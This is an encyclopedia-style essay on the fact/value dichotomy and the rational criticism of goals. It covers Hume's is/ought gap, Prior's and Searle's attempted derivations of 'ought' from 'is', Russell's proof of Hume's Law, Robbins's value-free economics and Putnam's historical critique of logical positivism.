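# The fact/value dichotomy and the rational criticism of goals

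## Facts, values, goals and the argument that links them

The fact/value distinction separates judgements that describe how things are, such as "the bridge is forty years old", from judgements that evaluate, such as "it was wrong to build it there". Many philosophers and economists have concluded from it that reason can settle disputes about facts but not disputes about values or the goals that rest on them. The usual source for this conclusion is the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who made two separate claims in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that readers often treat as one.

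In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is, such as that God exists or that people behave in a certain way, and then switch without warning to statements about what ought to be. He wrote that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who introduces it must explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Philosophers later developed this remark into Hume's Law, the stricter thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows logically from premises that are only about what is.

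The other claim, which Hume made in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, is that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's own finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some tiny discomfort. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person picks means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns otherwise. The person who would trade the world for an unscratched finger need not have made any mistake of this kind.

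Neither claim implies the other. If Hume's Law is true, it might still be unreasonable to prefer the world's destruction, because people might see, without deducing it from anything, that this is a terrible thing to prefer. Suppose instead that Hume's Law is false, and "Ann ought to visit her father" follows from plain facts about Ann and her father. Ann may still not care, and whether that makes her irrational, as opposed to unkind, is a further question.

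### Distinctions, goals and kinds of rationality

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the fact/value *dichotomy* but accepted the *distinction*. Telling evaluations from descriptions is often useful. A letting agent's advert may give a flat's floor area and also call it a good flat, and a sensible tenant notices which is which. Putnam compared this with telling chemical judgements from non-chemical ones, which is sometimes useful but has no deep consequences. The dichotomy is a much stronger claim. It holds that every judgement, or every component of one, is either factual or evaluative, and that only the factual ones can be objectively true or rationally supported. On this view, "a good flat" must divide completely into facts about the flat and an attitude of the agent's, which cannot be correct or mistaken.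 Putnam took from the pragmatist John Dewey the contrast between an ordinary distinction, which may not apply in some cases, and a dichotomy, which is supposed to apply everywhere. He wrote that the fact/value dichotomy is really the thesis that ethics is not about matters of fact.

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something a person wants as a means to something else. Someone who saves for a train ticket to visit a sister wants the money as a means, and probably wants the sister's company for its own sake. A means can be part of its end rather than a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the sonata. A goal can also be both final and instrumental, as when a person runs for health and for the pleasure of running.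 Hume's example of the scratched finger is shocking because it concerns a final goal. If the man wanted the world destroyed only because he believed a better one would replace it, others could argue with him about whether it would.

The word "rational" also has two meanings. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own beliefs, intentions and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. We can recognise this as incoherent without knowing whether the groceries are worth having. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action or attitude whether or not they move anyone. A gambler who stakes his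 life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent, but he ignores strong reasons not to do it.

A person can show both failings in pursuing the same goal. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. The counting brings her no great pleasure, serves no other purpose and takes time she could use better, so she lacks sufficient reason to do it. Talia also knows that she must keep track of the running total to finish, but she can't be bothered to. This second mistake is of a different sort, since she has no good reason to keep track of a worthless count. Fogal and Worsnip tie substantive rationality to the evidence a person has. Someone who is served petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic has a very good reason not to drink it, but is not irrational if they do.

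Some philosophers use the word "rational" only for coherence. They still think that people ought to respond to their reasons, but they don't call the failure to do so irrational, so the disagreement is partly verbal. It is also partly substantive, because much of the dispute about final goals is over whether they can have any fault other than incoherence.

### Four gaps between fact and value

When people speak of a gap between facts and values, they may mean any of four things.

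People who speak of a fact/value dichotomy may mean a logical gap between factual and evaluative sentences, which is Hume's Law. Pigden's *Naturalism* argues that this gap is less special than it looks. No one can use logic alone to derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, yet nobody proposes a fact/hedgehog distinction or suspects that statements about hedgehogs are really commands.

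People who distinguish facts from values may mean a difference between kinds of words. "Good", "bad" and "ought" evaluate, while "square", "wombat" and "beer" describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives these examples and describes a dispute over what evaluative words do. Cognitivists hold that they express beliefs, as descriptive words do. Noncognitivists hold that value judgements express attitudes or prescriptions rather than state facts. A desire for world peace cannot be true or false, any more than the command "Shut up!" can, and noncognitivists treat "peace is good" the same way. Other philosophers make the more modest claim that no combination of descriptive terms has quite the meaning of "good".

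A third gap lies in how people support their judgements. In *The Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) used pork as an example. An economist can study how the price of pork responds to supply and demand by asking people what they would pay or by watching them at the market. Robbins could not conceive of anyone verifying in this way that it is wrong to value pork, although whole peoples have lived by that belief.

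Finally, the gap between facts and values may be a difference in what exists. Hume asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. He said they would find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore also believed in a gap of this sort, but he thought goodness was a real, basic property of good things that nobody can analyse into anything else. So a person can believe in a deep gap and also believe that there are facts about value, though of a special kind.

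Philosophers have often treated evidence for one of these gaps as evidence for the rest. Dodd and Stern-Gillet (2010), in *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, complained that long familiarity had blurred ideas that ought to stay distinct. Pigden shows how inferences from one gap to another fail. "Hedgehog" and "*Erinaceus europeus*" mean the same, but a valid inference from a claim about one to a claim about the other needs a definition as an extra premise, so a logical gap does not prove a difference in meaning. Nor does a difference in meaning prove a difference in what exists. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts but refer to the same stuff, as people discovered through chemistry. Similarly, "good" might differ in meaning from every descriptive word and still refer to some ordinary property.

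Pigden does not discuss the gap in support, but the hedgehog example applies to it too. Statements about hedgehogs do not follow from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, yet people have excellent evidence for many of them. So the failure to deduce ethical judgements from non-ethical premises is not enough to show that they lack support. This matters because the gap in support bears most directly on whether anyone can criticise a goal by reasoning.

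### The linking argument

The step from a view about values to a view about goals needs an argument, and the most common one has two premises.

1. Value judgements and goals are not true or false.
2. Reason can assess only what is true or false, or the fit of means to ends.
3. So no final goal can be rational or irrational.

Most of this argument is in Hume. He wrote that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood, and that truth is agreement with the relations of ideas or with matters of fact. Passions, volitions and actions are complete in themselves and do not agree or disagree with anything in this way. Whatever cannot be true or false "can never be an object of our reason". The conclusion follows from the premises. A final goal, treated as final, is not a means to anything, so we cannot assess how well it serves a further end, and the first premise rules out assessing it as true or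 false. By this argument, we can criticise Talia for losing count but not for counting.

The first premise combines a claim about goals with a more disputed claim about value judgements. It is hard to deny that goals are neither true nor false. If a woman intends on Tuesday to go shopping on Wednesday, the fact that she has not yet gone does not make her intention false. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) likens intentions to an architect's blueprints, in contrast to sketches of a finished building. Realists dispute the claim about value judgements. They hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do, independent of anyone's deliberation, and that judgements about these facts can be true.

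Even if the realists are right, it does not follow that anyone's goals are open to criticism. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. On a desire-based theory of reasons, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires. It can therefore be true on this theory that the madman ought to press the button. His final goal generates his reasons, and nothing in the theory counts against that goal. On a value-based theory, what he ought to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing independently of his desires, so presumably he ought not to press it. Both theories allow truths about what he ought to do, so the existence of such truths cannot decide between them.

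Someone who wants to call the madman's goal irrational must therefore also establish that truths about value give the madman reasons whatever he wants, and that ignoring those reasons is a failure of rationality as well as a moral failure. Hume saw that the second claim was needed but rejected it, insisting that "laudable" and "blameable" do not mean the same as "reasonable" and "unreasonable". Philosophers who identify rationality with coherence can also reject it. They could say that the madman has overwhelming reason to stop, yet decline to call him irrational if his attitudes fit together.

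One can also accept the first premise and reject the second, as the example of fear suggests. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that fear suits someone in imminent danger and is irrational when a person feels it about something they know to be harmless. Yet on Hume's account fear, like any emotion, is no more true or false than thirst. Hume would trace the irrationality to a false belief behind the fear, but a man who is terrified of a spider he knows to be harmless has no such belief. A defender of the second premise could reply that the fear itself somehow represents the spider as dangerous, and so is false. But that reply gives up Hume's view that passions represent nothing, and goals might then represent their objects as worth having.

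Another weakness of the second premise is that it makes an exception for the fit of means to ends. An intention is not true or false, yet most people who accept the premise would call the shopper who will not get on the bike irrational. So they allow that reason can assess something without a truth value, and they need a further argument for why it cannot assess ends too. Hume avoided this difficulty by holding that only judgements can be unreasonable.

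Some philosophical traditions hold that normative judgements can be open to reasoning without describing facts. According to Putnam, many Kantian philosophers read "murder is wrong" as the imperative "do not murder", which describes no fact, but hold with Kant that reason can justify it. Contemporary expressivists think that normative judgements express attitudes or plans, and they often argue that their theory can account for the features that make practical deliberation look like genuine reasoning. Such an expressivist can sincerely call a final goal irrational while denying that the remark describes a fact.

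### "No room for argument"

The linking argument has had its largest practical effect in economics. Robbins held that scientific analysis can often help people settle political disagreements about means, but not those about ends. When people disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else live and let live, depending on how much the difference matters and how strong the opponents are. If two people differ over the morality of charging interest, and both understand what they are talking about, he thought "there is no room for argument". He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He thought it would never agree on the ethics of usury but might agree on the effects of state control of the discount rate, perhaps with Lenin dissenting.

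Economists had argued that an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that comparing different people's satisfactions has no scientific basis, and that even if it had one, it would not show whether governments ought to redistribute. Similarly, he was confident that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment, but he held that if a society thinks the policy is worth the unemployment, an economist as such cannot call it uneconomical.

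Robbins did allow some rational criticism of goals. He defined rational choice as choice "with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected", and he thought economics could show people that their aims conflict. For example, when conditions change at different rates in different countries, a government cannot have both stable prices and stable exchange rates, so it cannot rationally pursue both. On his account, a preference for an equal society is also not rational unless those who hold it understand what they would be giving up. If they understand this and still want an equal society, he thought their preference could not be rationally criticized any further.

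Robbins stopped there because he held that "ought" statements differ in kind from "is" statements and that observation cannot verify them. These claims about logic and scientific evidence rule out argument about ends only if deduction from facts and scientific verification are the only kinds of argument, which Robbins did not show. Mongin (2018) similarly finds that value neutrality and the principle that "ought" cannot be derived from "is" are essentially unrelated to a conclusion as strong as Robbins's separation of economics from ethics.

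The conclusion has lasted anyway. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, credits Robbins with championing a value-free conception of economics that is now widely, though not universally, accepted. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) finds that most economics textbooks still contain his basic principles. Putnam chose economics as his main example because economists advise governments directly. He contrasted Robbins's view with the work of Amartya Sen, who had long defended reasoned argument about ethical questions in welfare economics.

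Robbins himself ran into the difficulty on his last pages. He conceded that the significance of economics depends on an ultimate valuation, that it is desirable to choose with knowledge. With people who prefer to surrender to impulse, he wrote, "there can be no argument". Yet he then offered the start of an argument against them, that a revolt against reason is essentially a revolt against life itself.

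## Whether an "ought" can be derived from an "is"

In its simple form, Hume's Law is that no consistent set of descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when it cannot be false while they are all true. The law covers only consistent premises because, in standard logic, a contradiction entails every conclusion. A pair of short arguments from 1960 shows that this simple form is false.

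### Prior's dilemma

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a book of 1949 and then turned against it in his article *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960). Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives a simplified version of Prior's most famous example. It begins with a fact about tea:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

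This is valid, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. But the same "or" sentence can also serve as a premise:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, although it has a false premise. If the "or" sentence is normative, then the argument that starts from the popularity of tea has a descriptive premise and a normative conclusion. If the "or" sentence is not normative, then the argument for shooting New Zealanders has only descriptive premises, and its conclusion is certainly normative. Either way, descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion.

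Many people feel tricked by Prior. J. M. Shorter complained in 1961 that examples like these are useless to anyone deciding what to do. If a man believes the "or" sentence only because he thinks the English drink a lot of tea, and he then learns that they don't, he will give up the "or" sentence rather than conclude that New Zealanders ought to be shot. But amending Hume's Law to exclude the awkward cases isn't enough. Pigden credits Alasdair MacIntyre with the point that our only reason to believe the amended law would then be that nobody had yet found a counterexample to it.

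### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle offered a derivation that would tell somebody what to do. Philippa Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, had already argued from facts to an evaluation with the word "rude", but Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, aimed directly at an "ought". His argument has five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
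2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. By promising, Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith the money.

Searle added two premises to get from Jones's words to a promise. The first, which he took to be a fact about English, is that anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise. The second is that the conditions hold. For example, Jones and Smith must both be conscious and speak English, and Jones must not be joking, under hypnosis or acting in a play. Searle thought these were all empirical matters.

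Searle held that making a promise is, by definition, undertaking an obligation, since this commitment distinguishes a promise from a statement of intention. The last two steps of his derivation rely on what he called tautologies: other things being equal, someone who has placed himself under an obligation has that obligation, and people ought to do what they have an obligation to do.

The phrase "other things being equal" is meant to exclude cases where, for example, Jones has already promised the money to someone else or a relative will starve without it. Thomson and Thomson objected in 1964 that to say other things are equal is to say that nothing makes it false that Jones ought to pay, which looks like a moral premise. Searle had anticipated something like this. He held that the condition is met when nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, and that this need not involve any evaluation.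 His fallback was to move the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, agrees that the fallback meets the Thomsons' objection. But a conditional conclusion can still be a contentious moral claim, as "If the sovereign commands something, you ought to do it" is.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, in *The Promising Game* (1964), located the hidden moral premise in the rule of promising itself. Searle had compared promising to baseball, in which a player who meets certain conditions is out and must leave the field. Hare replied that "according to the rules of baseball, a player who meets these conditions must leave the field" is a tautology, but the rule itself is not, because it requires players to leave the field and that requirement does not follow from a definition. Similarly, it is a tautology that according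 to the rules of promising, anyone who says "I promise" in the right conditions takes on an obligation. To conclude that Jones really has an obligation, we must accept the rule, and Hare thought that accepting it means accepting a moral principle.

He imagined a society whose members have obligations, such as feeding their children, but cannot take one on just by saying so. When someone suggests that they start doing this, the others are baffled, because they don't see how saying "I hereby take on an obligation" could create one. To convince them, the person suggesting it has to persuade them to adopt the principle that people must do what they say they are undertaking to do. Adopting it gives them more than a new way of talking, because they then have to *do* things that they did not have to do before.

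Hare also accused Searle of using "promise" in two senses. If promising just means saying certain words in certain conditions, then Jones's words count as a promise, but it is not a tautology that promises create obligations. If promising means taking on an obligation, then that is a tautology, but Jones's words don't count as a promise unless we accept the principle.

Searle answered some of these objections in his original article. He distinguished asking whether we should have an institution of promising from asking, within the institution, whether people ought to keep their promises. He thought the second question was as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also argued that it does not help to say that "promise" was an evaluative word all along, because then the facts about what Jones said and what the words mean would already entail an evaluation at step 2.

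Pigden replies by applying the same derivation to duelling, an institution that most people now reject. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in Catholicism, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Under the rules of duelling, a valid challenge obliged Winchelsea to fight or apologise, so by Searle's reasoning he ought to have done one or the other. But some people who understood duelling thought it was barbaric, and they could deny that Winchelsea had any such duty. The radical philosopher William Godwin took the same attitude to promises, holding that we should do what is just whether or not we have promised to do it. This view is eccentric, but Godwin did not misunderstand the word "promise".

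In 1969 Searle answered a similar objection by claiming that people can only have obligations they have in some way accepted, as Jones had and Winchelsea had not. Pigden thinks this misdescribes how people have used the idea of obligation. Orestes thought he had to avenge his father, and Hume pointed out that subjects all over the world believed they were born owing obedience to their prince.

Hare and Pigden have the stronger argument, because Searle needs the link between promising and obligation to be true by definition, and Godwin could deny that link without any confusion about words. Searle does derive a weaker kind of "ought". If Carlsen has put Anand in check, then by the rules of chess Anand ought to get out of check. But it doesn't follow that Anand has any reason to keep playing by the rules.

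Even if Searle's argument had succeeded, it would not have shown that an "ought" follows from an "is" by logic alone. An inference that depends on what words mean, such as one from "hedgehog" to "*Erinaceus europeus*", is logically valid only with a definition as an added premise. Searle's argument needs such premises too, so it bears on whether definitions can connect facts to obligations. Prior's examples rely only on logic and therefore need a different answer.

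### Repairing the law

Pigden's own answer begins from the old idea that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing new. Prior's examples are counterexamples to that idea too, since a conclusion can mention shooting New Zealanders when the premise doesn't. But the argument stays valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with any other predicate. If tea-drinking is common in England, it also follows that tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander is a hedgehog. Pigden proved that in first-order logic, the logic of words like "and", "not", "all" and "some", any non-logical term that appears in a valid argument's conclusion but not in its premises can be replaced in this way. So facts can entail an "ought" only when the "ought" can be replaced without making the argument invalid. In the argument for shooting New Zealanders, the "ought" can't be replaced in the conclusion alone,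 but it was already in the premises.

This proof works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog" and not a logical word like "not". Deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation and permission, usually treat it as a logical word. Pigden responded by arguing that there is no such thing as deontic logic. He objected, among other things, that the standard systems make every tautology obligatory, which implies that it ought to be either raining or not raining.

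Gerhard Schurz gave a longer proof that allows "ought" to be a logical word. He showed that if facts entail a conclusion containing an "ought", we can replace whatever comes *inside* the "ought" and the entailment still holds. If they entail a conclusion that includes "we ought to smite the godless", they also entail the same conclusion about smiting the godly, so nobody could use such a conclusion to decide whom to smite. But Schurz's proof covers only logics without certain principles linking "ought" to "is". He also had to start with a list of normative expressions, and opponents of Hume's Law often disagree about what belongs on it.

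### Russell's theorem

In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), the logician Gillian Russell asked whether a sentence's truth would change if the standards of right and wrong were different and everything else stayed the same.

To make this precise, she used models made up of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each model has a set of worlds, *W*, one of which is the actual world. The worlds that count as ideal form a subset, *S*, which must contain at least one world and may contain all of them. The model also specifies which basic sentences are true at which worlds. A sentence about tea is true in the model if it is true at the actual world. "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* is true at every ideal world, and "it is possible that *p*" is true if *p* is true at some world in *W*.

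An *S*-shift, as Russell calls it, changes which worlds are in *S* and leaves everything else alone. A sentence is normative if it is true in at least one model and some *S*-shift of that model makes it false. If no *S*-shift can turn it from true to false, it is descriptive. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is descriptive, because changing which worlds are ideal does not change what people drink. "Jones ought to pay" is normative, because we can swap in ideal worlds where Jones keeps his money. "Either Jones ought to pay or he doesn't have to" contains the word "ought" but is descriptive by this test, because it is true in every model. Russell applies the same test to a set of premises taken together.

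Her theorem is then as follows:

A descriptive set of premises does not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every *S*-shift of every model in which the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then the premises are true in some model, and the conclusion is false in an *S*-shift of that model. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the shift. The argument is therefore invalid, because the shifted model has true premises and a false conclusion.

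Prior's argument from the popularity of tea has a descriptive premise. Its conclusion, the "or" sentence about tea and New Zealanders, is normative, because in a model where the English don't drink much tea, its truth depends entirely on what happens to New Zealanders in the ideal worlds. But the exception applies, because if tea-drinking is common, it stays common whatever the ideals are, and so the "or" sentence stays true. Hume's Law doesn't cover the argument for shooting New Zealanders, because its premises are normative when taken together. An *S*-shift can make the "or" sentence false while tea-drinking remains uncommon.

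George Mavrodes raised another difficulty in 1964. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "cannot" implies "not ought", and the fact that Ben cannot lift a lorry entails that it is not the case that he ought to. The premise is descriptive, because an *S*-shift does not change which worlds are possible, and the conclusion is normative. But if Ben lifts the lorry in no possible world, then he lifts it in no ideal world either, however we choose the ideal worlds, so the exception applies again.

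Russell argues that this exception is not ad hoc, because other barriers besides Hume's Law need one too. She adapts a story from the philosopher David Lewis about two gods who live on different mountains. Each god knows every truth expressible without words like "I" and "here", including that one god is angry and the other generous. Neither can deduce "I am the angry god" from this. But if they know that all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain", since that is true whichever god is speaking.

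The exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. Descriptive premises stay true under every *S*-shift, so any normative conclusion they entail must stay true as well. The theorem therefore does not rule out such arguments, but they establish only what would hold on any choice of ideals, so they cannot help anyone choose between ideals.

It also doesn't settle the dispute over promising. There are models in which Jones says the words but doesn't pay in some ideal world, so his words alone do not entail that he ought to pay. We could add the premise that if he said the words, he ought to pay, but an *S*-shift can make that premise false, so it is normative. Searle could reply that the premise is true by definition, so we should exclude models in which it is false. Whether he is right depends on what "promise" means, which we cannot determine by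 logic.

Russell and Greg Restall had published an earlier version in 2010, with no exception and a stricter test for being normative. A sentence counted as normative only if every model in which it was true could be changed to make it false, either by changing which worlds were ideal or by adding worlds. One of the two objections in Vranas's *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010) was that "*A* is necessary" entails "*A* is obligatory", because what is true at every possible world is true at every ideal one. Restall and Russell's definitions made the premise descriptive and the conclusion normative, so their version of Hume's Law was false in any language that could express necessity.

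Vranas thought his other objection was more serious. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is clearly a moral sentence, but it failed the strict test because, in a model where Jane is not a citizen, it is true whatever the ideals are. It wasn't descriptive either, so Restall and Russell's law didn't apply to it. The same was true of "every citizen ought to vote".

Russell's later proof answers both objections. A sentence now needs only one model in which changing the ideals makes it false, and a model in which Jane is a citizen meets this requirement. The inference from "necessary" to "obligatory" falls under the exception, because if *A* is true at every world, no choice of ideal worlds can make it false that *A* ought to be. However, Hume's Law now comes with a qualification, which Restall and Russell had hoped to avoid.

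### From Hume's Law to the dichotomy

Hume's Law is therefore true in several carefully stated forms. Pigden's hedgehog example already counts against the common inference from the law to the claim that values are not facts. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, adds that the same sort of barrier exists between kinds of claims that nobody doubts are factual.

Claims about particular cases do not entail universal claims. Burgess and Maclean were Cambridge spies who fled to Russia, and that stays true however many other spies we add to a model. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model that contains only those two, but it becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee. Similarly, claims about the past do not entail substantive claims about the future, because we can change a model's future without changing its past. Prior's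 trick works here too, since "The philosopher G. E. Moore belonged to the Apostles" entails "Moore belonged to the Apostles, or there will be a climate catastrophe". Russell proves all these barriers in the same general way. Nobody concludes from them that there is a fact/future dichotomy or that "all the spies fled" merely expresses an attitude. We should not draw the matching conclusion about "ought" either.

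A noncognitivist could say that Hume's Law supports the view that value judgements express attitudes, even if it doesn't prove it. That view would explain why we cannot deduce value judgements from facts, and a good explanation is some evidence for a theory. Pigden answers that logic already explains the gap without any claim about attitudes. If valid arguments never introduce anything substantively new, then we can't deduce "ought" from premises without it, whether "ought" expresses an attitude or describes a fact.

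Hume's Law is also compatible with the facts settling what is right. Many philosophers think that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way too. On this view, the pain someone causes and their reasons for causing it might make it *necessary* that they acted wrongly. Pigden points out that this does not conflict with Hume's Law, because a sentence connecting those facts to the wrongness would not be a truth of logic, even if it could not have been false.

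Putnam also denied that the law supports the dichotomy, but for a different reason. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, he read Hume as claiming that no "ought" follows from a judgement that describes a *matter of fact*. He argued that this claim rested entirely on Hume's metaphysical idea of what a matter of fact is, so it was never a purely formal point about inference. Pigden, however, thinks that Hume was making a point about logic. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, taught that the conclusion of a valid syllogism has no new matter in it, and the is/ought passage applies this to morality. Thomas Reid, who thought that moral judgements describe something, happily accepted Hume's remark.

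Reid's example shows that a person can accept the law without accepting Hume's metaphysics, and Russell's proof does not use that metaphysics either. So Putnam was wrong if he meant that the law has no other support. He may still have been right about why so many readers thought the law separated values from facts. If they already assumed that a matter of fact could not include a value, then the dichotomy came from that assumption, which they would need to defend separately.

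## Putnam's historical case against the dichotomy

In the first chapter of *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, Putnam traced the history of the assumption that a matter of fact cannot include a value. He argued that philosophers from Hume to the logical positivists excluded values by defining "fact" very narrowly. That definition also excluded electrons and bacteria. Putnam thought that when the positivists widened it to include these, they lost their reason for excluding values.

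The logical positivists were philosophers and scientists, many of them in the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s. They held that a statement can be true or false only if experience can test it or logic and definitions settle it. They called all other statements, including ethical ones, cognitively meaningless.

### From sense impressions to whole theories

On Putnam's reading, Hume thought that ideas represent things by resembling them, as pictures do, though they can resemble things in smell or touch as well as sight. The idea of an apple resembles an apple, but no idea resembles the wrongness of ingratitude. So Hume treated ingratitude as he had treated wilful murder, and concluded that the crime "is not any particular fact". Putnam agreed that this follows if ideas work like pictures, but he rejected that theory.

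Hume used the same test on causes. We see one billiard ball hit another and the second one move, but we have no sense impression of the first ball causing the second to move, so Hume thought our minds add the necessity. Putnam found it odd that many philosophers reject this argument about causes and still believe Hume showed there are no ethical facts. They need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

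Hume still thought that people could be wise about ethics, because he expected impartial and well-informed people to approve of the same things. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, was harsher. In *The Unity of Science* he classed ethical statements with metaphysics, as unverifiable and therefore nonsense. But Carnap kept changing his mind about what makes a statement factual:

- In 1928, he held that we can translate every factual statement into statements about a person's own sense experiences.
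- In 1936, he required only that scientists be able to reduce factual terms to observation terms by certain specified methods.
- In 1938, he allowed terms like "electron" into science without any definition or reduction, as long as the whole theory predicts our experiences better than we could without them.

The positivists had to make these changes to accommodate science. After Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, almost all working physicists accepted that atoms were real. Biologists knew about bacteria only through microscopes, and the positivists did not count looking through a microscope as observation. Under the first two tests, Carnap had to either translate statements about electrons into statements about what people observe or dismiss them as nonsense, along with ethics.

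The third test allowed talk of electrons to count as factual, but it applied to theories rather than single sentences. "Electrons have negative charge" yields predictions only when combined with the rest of physics and assumptions about the instruments. So Carnap could no longer decide whether a single sentence was factual by comparing it with experience.

Carnap tried to sort the vocabulary of science into observation terms, such as "blue", "hot" and "warmer than", and theoretical terms, such as "electron". Putnam objected that a lot of ordinary description fits neither group. "Irritated" is not an observation term in Carnap's sense, because there is no very simple test for it. If it is a theoretical term, anyone who calls someone irritated is relying on a theory that all irritated people, and nobody else, share some brain state, an idea Putnam called science fiction.

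Putnam also argued that positivism refutes itself, because "cognitively meaningful" is not an observation term, a theoretical term of physics or a term of logic. Damböck explains in *Carnap's Noncognitivism* that Carnap judged linguistic frameworks by whether they are useful, not by whether they are true. Carnap could therefore have replied that his criterion of meaning was a proposal to be judged by its usefulness. But people who want to argue about ethics could then decline the proposal without making a mistake.

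### Fact, convention and value

The positivists also had to find a place for mathematics, which does not seem to report experience. They used Immanuel Kant's distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, such as "robins have feathers". Kant thought mathematics was synthetic even though we can know it without experience. The positivists replied that it was analytic and depended only on our conventions for using symbols.

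The logical positivists used an argument by elimination against ethics. They held that every statement that can be true or false is either analytic or factual. "Lying is wrong" is not true by definition, and no observation can test it, so they concluded that it is neither true nor false.

In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine attacked the idea that we can sort all statements in this way. The principle that energy is conserved, for example, has to fit with experiments, but physicists also shape their concepts to keep their theories elegant, which the positivists would have called a matter of convention. There is therefore no good way to say whether the principle is a fact or a convention. Scientists may also adopt a sentence as a convention and later give it up because of an experiment. Quine compared our knowledge to a grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention", and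 doubted that any thread in it was completely black or white.

Putnam thought Quine at first went too far in rejecting the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. "All bachelors are unmarried" is trivially true, as Quine later conceded. But the distinction may not apply to mathematics or the conservation of energy just because it applies to statements like this one, and it does not show that all the remaining statements describe facts in the same way.

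The economist and philosopher Vivian Walsh extended Quine's image. If a theory can be black with fact and white with convention, Walsh wrote, then for all the positivists could tell it might also be "red with values". They held that experience confirms or refutes only whole theories, so they could not test each part separately to rule out values. Putnam concluded that the classical argument for the dichotomy had collapsed.

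Walsh's step is weaker than Quine's, because Carnap's 1938 test can still exclude some value judgements. Physics predicts much less without the word "electron", but adding "lying is wrong" to physics does not improve its predictions. Someone who thinks we can only test whole theories can therefore still exclude that sentence.

Some philosophers who held this view of testing did keep ethics apart from science. In *Sociopolitical Engagement and Scientific Value Freedom*, Uebel (2025) reports that Otto Neurath, another member of the Vienna Circle, dismissed normative ethics as meaningless even though he believed that many incompatible theories can fit the same observations. In *On Entanglement of Fact and Value in the Views of Hilary Putnam*, Rosiak-Zięba (2018) points out that Quine also separated ethics from science, and complains that Putnam barely mentions Neurath and seems to choose his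 history to suit his thesis.

Walsh's image better fits values that scientists and historians cannot simply leave out. A historian may need the word "cruel" to explain a rebellion, and scientists use standards like simplicity to choose between theories. But Putnam needs separate arguments to show that these are values and that they belong with ethical values.

### The "disinflated" distinction

Putnam sought to "disinflate" the dichotomy into a modest distinction that he accepted. He began with judgements that use words like "ought", "right", "wrong", "virtue" and "vice" in an ethical way. This class has vague edges, but it exists. Its existence does not imply that its members share some deep property, or that everything outside the class is of one kind. Theorems, weather reports and explanations of why someone is irritated are all outside it, and they have little else in common.

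Putnam also complained that the positivists drew conclusions about all values after looking only at ethics. He claimed, mistakenly, that *Facts and Values*, by the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, mentions no value judgements outside ethics. *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy* (Bergström, 2002) quotes a passage from the book in which Stevenson discusses judgements about beauty and good manners.

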